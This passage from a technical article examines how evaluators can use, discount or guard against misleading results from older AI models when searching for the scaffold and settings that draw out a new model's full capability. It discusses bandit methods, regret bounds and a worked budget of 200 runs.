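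If the old runs count in full, A starts with Beta(13, 9), which averages 59%, and B starts with Beta(3, 19), which averages 14%. The chance that B's draw is higher than A's is 0.046%, or about one in 2,200.

The chance that the search tries B at all in 100 runs is below 5%, and it shrinks as the search gathers more data on A. Once the estimate of A's success rate has settled near 65%, B wins only about one draw in five million. The evaluators would report a success rate of 65% for a model that could reach 85%, and nothing in their new data would look wrong, because A did slightly better than the old results predicted.

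If each old run counts as one tenth of a new run, A starts with 1.2 successes and 0.8 failures, and B with 0.2 and 1.8. The chance that B wins the first draw rises to 20.8%. Even if A's rate were known exactly, B would still win about 7% of draws, so a 100-run search would almost certainly try B.

### How much a wrong prior can cost

Researchers usually measure the damage as regret, which is the gap between the best configuration's average and the chosen one's, summed over all runs. In the example, each run of A adds 0.2 successes to the regret, so 100 runs of A add 20.

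Liu and Li analysed Thompson sampling with two options and two possible descriptions of the options, only one of them true. If the prior gives the true description a small probability p, regret over T runs can grow in proportion to

√(T / p).

Lowering p from 50% to 0.5% therefore makes the worst-case regret about ten times as large. If p is close to 1, the worst-case regret is proportional to √((1 − p)T), which is much smaller. Liu and Li prove that neither result can be improved by more than a constant factor.

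Their proof also shows why more data may not correct a misled search. Let p_t be the probability that the search assigns to the true description after t results. The average of 1/p_t over many searches never changes. If the prior gives the true description a probability of 1%, this average stays at 100. In most searches, p_t eventually approaches 1, so 1/p_t does as well. To keep the average at 100, p_t must fall far below 1% in a few searches. These searches get unlucky early results and then rarely run the option that could correct them.

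These are worst cases. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) notes that the hardest examples for longer searches can give the truth a lower prior probability. A search whose prior is fixed and only moderately wrong may do much better.

### Two cases that a search cannot tell apart

Regret counts every failed run as a loss, but evaluators mainly want to know which configuration is best. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (Yang, Tan and Cheung, 2025) studies this goal. The search must name the best configuration with at most a probability δ of being wrong, using as few new runs as possible.

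They compare two cases, each with two configurations, A and B. In the first, A is slightly better than B on both the old and new models, so the old results are right. In the second, A performs as before, but B is better than A on the new model by the same small amount, even though B did even worse on the old model than in the first case. The old results favour A in both cases, and a cold start would need the same number of runs in each.

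Yang and colleagues prove that if a method needs far fewer runs than a cold start in the first case, it needs more than a cold start in the second. The excess grows without limit as δ and the difference between the configurations shrink together. Without more information, no method can both save runs when old results are good and always match a cold start when they are bad.

The A and B scaffolds show why. Suppose B's true rate on the new model is either 10%, as on the old model, or 85%. Until the search first runs B, its data don't depend on which rate is true, because the old results and A's success rate on the new model are the same in both cases. So a method that leaves B untested in 95% of searches when B is bad also leaves it untested in 95% of searches when B is good. The method saves runs by skipping B, so it has no new results from B to check whether skipping it was right.

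Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, prove a matching result for regret. In their version, the old results come from exactly the same distribution in both cases, and there can be any number of them. With T new runs, B is worse than A by T^(−β) in the first case, where β is between 0 and ½, and slightly better than A in the second. Any method that substantially beats a cold start in the first case has a regret of at least the order of

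T^(1−β)

in the second, while a good cold start stays near √T. With β = 0.25, making the search four times as long multiplies the regret by 2.8, compared with about 2 for the cold start. Even exact knowledge of the old model's averages would not help, because the missing information is about the new model.

The same limit appears in pricing. *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data* (2025) shows that a seller who sets prices using past sales data cannot, in the worst case, do better than starting without that data unless they know something about how much demand has changed. The paper calls this limit conservative because a seller can often estimate the change in practice.

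The proofs rely on small differences between configurations, which take many runs to measure. A large change is easy to detect once the search tests for it. Three runs of B would all fail 73% of the time if its success rate is still 10%, but only 0.3% of the time if the rate is now 85%. Telling B apart from A is harder. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detection, evaluators would need about 70 runs of each scaffold if B's rate is 85%, and about 325 of each if it is 75%.

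Even at three runs per configuration, checking all 180 configurations in the running example would take 540 runs on a single task.

### Methods that use a bias bound

A bias bound is the missing information that the proofs call for. For each configuration x, it is a number V(x) with

|f_old(x) − f_new(x)| ≤ V(x).

MIN-UCB, the method of Cheung and Lyu, calculates two upper limits for each configuration's score on the new model. Let n be the number of new runs, m the number of old runs, and L a term that grows slowly during the search:

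cold limit = new average + √(2L / n)

warm limit = pooled average + √(2L / (n + m)) + V × m / (n + m).

The pooled average combines all n + m runs. The square roots allow for chance, and the last term allows for the shift between models. For each configuration, MIN-UCB uses the smaller of the two limits, and it then runs the configuration with the highest result. If V is large, the warm limit is also large, so the method uses the other limit and ignores the old results.

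Suppose the search has run B four times on the new model, with three successes. For a success rate measured over n runs, 1.22/√n is a reasonable allowance for luck at 95% confidence. The cold limit is 75 + 61 = 136%, which is above 100% and so rules nothing out. The pooled average is 5 successes in 24 runs, or 21%, and its allowance for luck is 25 points. With V = 10 points, the warm limit is 21 + 25 + 8 = 54%, so the search would abandon B in favour of A. But B's rate has risen by 75 points, so V = 10 is too low. Any valid V is at least 75, which puts the warm limit above 100% and makes B's old results useless to the search.

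LUCB-H, the method of Yang and colleagues, calculates lower limits in the same way and takes the larger of the two. In each round, it runs the two configurations with the highest upper limits. It stops when the top configuration's lower limit is at least as high as the other's upper limit.

The guaranteed savings depend on how far a configuration falls short of the best one on the new model, written Δ, and on

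ω = V + (old average − new average).

For a configuration with m old runs, MIN-UCB saves about m × (1 − ω/Δ)² new runs and LUCB-H saves about m × (1 − 4ω/Δ). Either method saves nothing if the expression in its brackets is negative. This table shows the savings as a share of m when Δ is 20 points and the configuration's true average hasn't changed.

| Bias bound V | MIN-UCB | LUCB-H |
|---|---|---|
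| 2 points | 81% | 60% |
| 5 points | 56% | 0% |
| 10 points | 25% | 0% |
| 20 points | 0% | 0% |

The two methods have different goals and the formulas leave out constants, so the columns do not show which method is better. Each method's bound must be clearly smaller than the differences between configurations.

The direction of the shift also matters. Suppose V is 10. If a poor configuration's true average was 10 points lower on the old model, ω is zero and all of its old runs count. If it was 10 points higher, ω is 20 and none count. New releases usually score higher overall, which helps. Evaluators could also add the average improvement to every old score, so that V has to cover only the differences from that average, but they would first have to estimate the improvement from new runs.

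Yang and colleagues tested LUCB-H on five artificial configurations. When the old results were misleading, it needed about as many new runs as a cold start. When they were helpful, it needed far fewer, but the advantage shrank as V grew. Setting V somewhat too low for the inferior configurations did little harm, but when they also set it too low for the best configuration, LUCB-H did worse than a cold start. In a capability search, the dangerous mistake is therefore setting V too low for a configuration that has improved a lot.

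Thompson sampling can also use a bias bound. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe one method in *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift*. They score each configuration by the median of three numbers: its average on the new model, a random draw based on new results, and a random draw based on old and new results combined. If these are 70, 80 and 30, the median is 70, so the low draw caused by the old results has no effect.

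The median is still too low for the best configuration if its new average also happens to be low, because two of the three numbers are then too low. The search then rarely runs that configuration and gets few new results to correct the error. Li and colleagues therefore raise the third draw by an amount that depends on V. Without this step, their analysis contains a regret term that grows exponentially with the number of old runs of the best configuration, so a larger archive could make the search worse.

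In the simulations, the best of ten configurations averaged 0.8 on the new model but only 0.5 in the old data, below the other nine, which averaged 0.6 there. The method had the lowest regret of those tested, including MIN-UCB and ordinary Thompson sampling. However, the simulations ran for 10,000 rounds and usually set V to the exact size of the shift, which evaluators of a new AI model would not know.

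MIN-UCB and LUCB-H both start by running every configuration once. In the example with 180 configurations and twenty tasks, running each configuration once on every task takes 3,600 runs, already more than the 3,000 estimated above for the warm-started search.

### Where could a bias bound come from?

Cheung and Lyu point to several ways of estimating a bound in other fields, such as cross-validation, in which researchers test a choice of V on held-out data. These approaches suit a company with years of sales records or a hospital with earlier trials, but evaluators of AI models have only a few releases to compare, and each may differ from the last in its own way.

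CORE-Bench gives a rough idea of how large a bound would need to be. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, the score fell by 9 points in CORE-Agent but rose by about 36 in Claude Code, so a single bound for both scaffolds would have to be at least 36 points. On Opus 4.5, CORE-Agent was 36 points behind Claude Code, so Δ is 36. With a 36-point bound, ω for CORE-Agent is 36 + 9 = 45, which is more than Δ, so MIN-UCB would save no runs. A separate 9-point bound for CORE-Agent would save a number of new runs equal to a quarter of the old ones, but nobody could have known beforehand which scaffold needed the narrow bound. The scores are noisy, so the true shifts could be smaller.

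Evaluators could re-run some old configurations on the new model and use the largest shift they find as the bound for the rest. If they pick 10 of the 180 configurations at random, each of the other 170 has, by symmetry, a 1 in 11 chance of having shifted by more than all ten. On average, the bound would therefore be too low for about 15 configurations, the ones whose results shifted most.

Noise causes the opposite problem, making configurations appear to shift when they haven't. With the noise level from METR's example, a configuration's average over six passes through twenty tasks has a standard error of 3.7 points. The difference between an old and a new average then has a standard error of 5.3 points. Even if no configuration had changed, the largest of ten measured shifts would typically be about 10 points. In the table above, a bound of that size leaves MIN-UCB with a quarter of its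 savings and LUCB-H with none. Re-testing the ten configurations would take 1,200 runs.

The sample usually isn't random either, because evaluators tend to re-run the configurations that did best on the old model. The re-runs give no information about how the new model does on configurations where the old one failed. A configuration that uses a new option has no old score, so its bound is infinite and the search has to treat it as a cold start.

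Cheung and Lyu say their impossibility result means that no method can learn V from new data and still be guaranteed to beat a cold start. Re-running a sample of configurations also estimates V from new data, so it avoids the result only by assuming that untested configurations shift about as much as tested ones. Choosing the sample at random makes this assumption more reasonable. The assumption is hardest to defend for scaffolds that the old model could not use properly, because a new ability would change those scores most.

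The bound on how far old results may differ from new ones can be tighter for some settings than for others. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) measures the bias of old data separately for different directions in feature space, using statistical models where the score is a weighted sum of features. By analogy, evaluators might allow only a small shift in the effect of the token budget and a large one in the effect of a scaffold, but they would need evidence for each limit.

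Old results can also reduce noise without any bound on their bias. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (2025) describes a method that works however biased the old signal is, provided each new result is paired with that signal. In a capability search, the signal could be the old model's score on the same task in the same configuration. If the new model has attempted only ten of the twenty tasks, evaluators can check whether those ten were unusually easy for the old model and adjust the new average accordingly. This makes each test more precise, but it doesn't determine whether to run a configuration that did badly before.

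### Priors that fade

Without a reliable bound, evaluators can make old results lose influence during the search. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, do this with a prior π(x), which is the user's probability that configuration x is the best one. At test n, the optimizer chooses the configuration with the largest value of

acquisition(x) × π(x)^(β/n),

where β sets how strong the prior is. As n grows, the exponent approaches zero and the search becomes an ordinary one.

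Suppose the old results make the inherited scaffold ten times as likely to be the best as a new one. For a search with 40 tests, the default rule in the paper's experiments gives β = 40/10 = 4. The inherited scaffold's advantage then fades like this:

| Test number | Factor in favour of the inherited scaffold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 1.3 |

Hvarfner and colleagues prove that, when the acquisition function is expected improvement, the worst-case loss is at most

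(largest π / smallest π)^(β/n)

times the loss of an ordinary search. In this example, the factor is 1.3 by the last test. The guarantee requires π to be above zero everywhere, so it fails if the evaluators exclude a configuration completely.

In one experiment, the researchers deliberately placed a narrow prior in the worst part of the space. After 100 tests on one artificial function and two simulated tuning problems, πBO had recovered and reached about the same result as an ordinary optimizer. Good priors helped a great deal. On an image-classification task, with publicly available default settings as the prior, πBO did better after four tests than an ordinary optimizer did after 50.

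Even with this safeguard, the early tests go mostly to the inherited region, whether or not it is any good. The prior fades just as fast when the old results are right. In a search of only ten or so tests, a misleading prior may still have a strong influence at the end. Only π fades, so if the old scores are also in the surrogate, they keep their influence there.

### Counting old runs at a discount

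Evaluators can instead reduce the weight of old runs from the start, as in the example with the two scaffolds. This table extends that example. The last column shows how many runs of B it would take for B's estimated rate to reach A's 65%, assuming that A's rate is already known and that B succeeds at its true rate of 85%.

| Weight of an old run | Old runs per scaffold, as counted | Chance that B gets the first run | New runs of B needed |
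|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.05% | 57 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.2% | 29 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 21% | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 2 |

Discounting old results limits how many new results it takes to overturn a wrong one. It also makes the search much more likely to collect those new results, but doesn't guarantee it. If the old results were right, discounting mostly wastes a few early runs of B. It also loses useful information about close competitors, for which 20 old runs would have been worth much more than 2.

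The right weight for old results depends on how similar the model versions are, which evaluators don't know. Feurer and colleagues' ranking weights adapt to new results, but only from configurations the search has run.

Another method, ARROW-CB, tries several weights between ignoring the old data and using all of it, and spends a fixed share of its runs on random exploration. It needs no bound on the old data's bias. According to Cheung and Lyu, when choosing from a fixed list of options, its guarantee is no better than that of a simple method that explores for a while, picks a winner and ignores old data. ARROW-CB's regret bound is at least of the order K^(1/3) T^(2/3) for K configurations and T runs, while a good cold start has about √(KT). For 4 configurations and 1,000 runs, that is 159 against 63, leaving out constants. ARROW-CB may still do well in practice when the old data are good.

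### Reserving runs for a cold search

The most direct safeguard is to spend part of the budget as if there were no old results. For example, evaluators can give half of the runs to a cold search and half to a warm-started one, then keep the better configuration. Apart from errors in comparing the two, the result is at least as good as that of a cold search with half the budget, however misleading the old results are. This guarantee needs no bias bound. The drawback is that the warm-started search gets only half the runs, which matters most when the old results are good. The guarantee is consistent with the impossibility results because the combined search is not guaranteed to match a cold start with the full budget.

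A smaller reserve can also work if good configurations are not too rare. If a share q of all configurations would beat the inherited one, the chance that at least one of r random tests hits such a configuration is

1 − (1 − q)^r.

Ten random tests have an 89% chance of including at least one better configuration if a fifth of all configurations are better, 65% if a tenth are, and 10% if one in a hundred is. The search must also test that configuration enough times to notice that it is better.

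A search needs to reserve some runs for new options. Transfer TPE reserves some of its early samples for new ranges of values, but evaluators who adjust a scaffold by hand have to set aside these runs themselves. They could also reserve some runs to test the inherited scaffold with a component removed.

### An illustration with 200 runs

The following division of runs is an invented example. A run is one attempt at one task, and the evaluators have 200 to use. The archive has 20 old runs for each of scaffolds A, B, C and D, in which the old model succeeded 12, 2, 8 and 5 times respectively. The new model can also use a fifth scaffold, E, which the old model could not run.

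| Part of the budget | Runs | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Cold screening | 40 | Ten runs of each old scaffold, whatever its old score |
| New option | 20 | Ten runs of E with the inherited prompt and ten with a short, plain prompt |
| Guided search | 80 | Thompson sampling over all configurations, with old runs counted at one tenth |
| Final measurement | 60 | The best configuration, on tasks that the search did not use |

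If B now succeeds 85% of the time, it has a 95% chance of at least seven successes in its ten screening runs. The weight given to old runs still matters after screening. If A and B both succeed at their true rates during screening, B's draw then beats A's about two times in three when old runs count one tenth, but only about once in 50 when they count in full. With full weight, the search would mostly ignore the good results it had just collected.

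E gets two prompts because the inherited prompt may not suit it. Ten runs per prompt is a weak test. If all ten fail, the true success rate with that prompt could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

The guided search uses most of its runs on the strongest candidates. If A has had about 30 runs by the end and B about 50, B's observed success rate will be higher than A's in roughly 98% of cases. The final measurement then estimates B's success rate on tasks that weren't used to choose it, with a standard error of about 4.6 points.

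If the old results were right and A is still the best, the evaluators have used 30 screening runs on B, C and D and 20 runs on E, a quarter of the budget. Adding those 50 runs to the final measurement would have reduced its standard error from 6.2 points to 4.5. But if the old results were wrong, the extra runs keep the evaluators from reporting 65% for a model that can reach 85%.

This plan works because there are only five scaffolds. Giving ten runs to each of 180 configurations would take 1,800 runs, so the evaluators have to screen each scaffold with a single prompt, reasoning setting and token budget. If they use the old model's settings, B may fail its screening for the same reason as before. A generous token budget and a high reasoning setting would make that less likely, but each run would use more compute.
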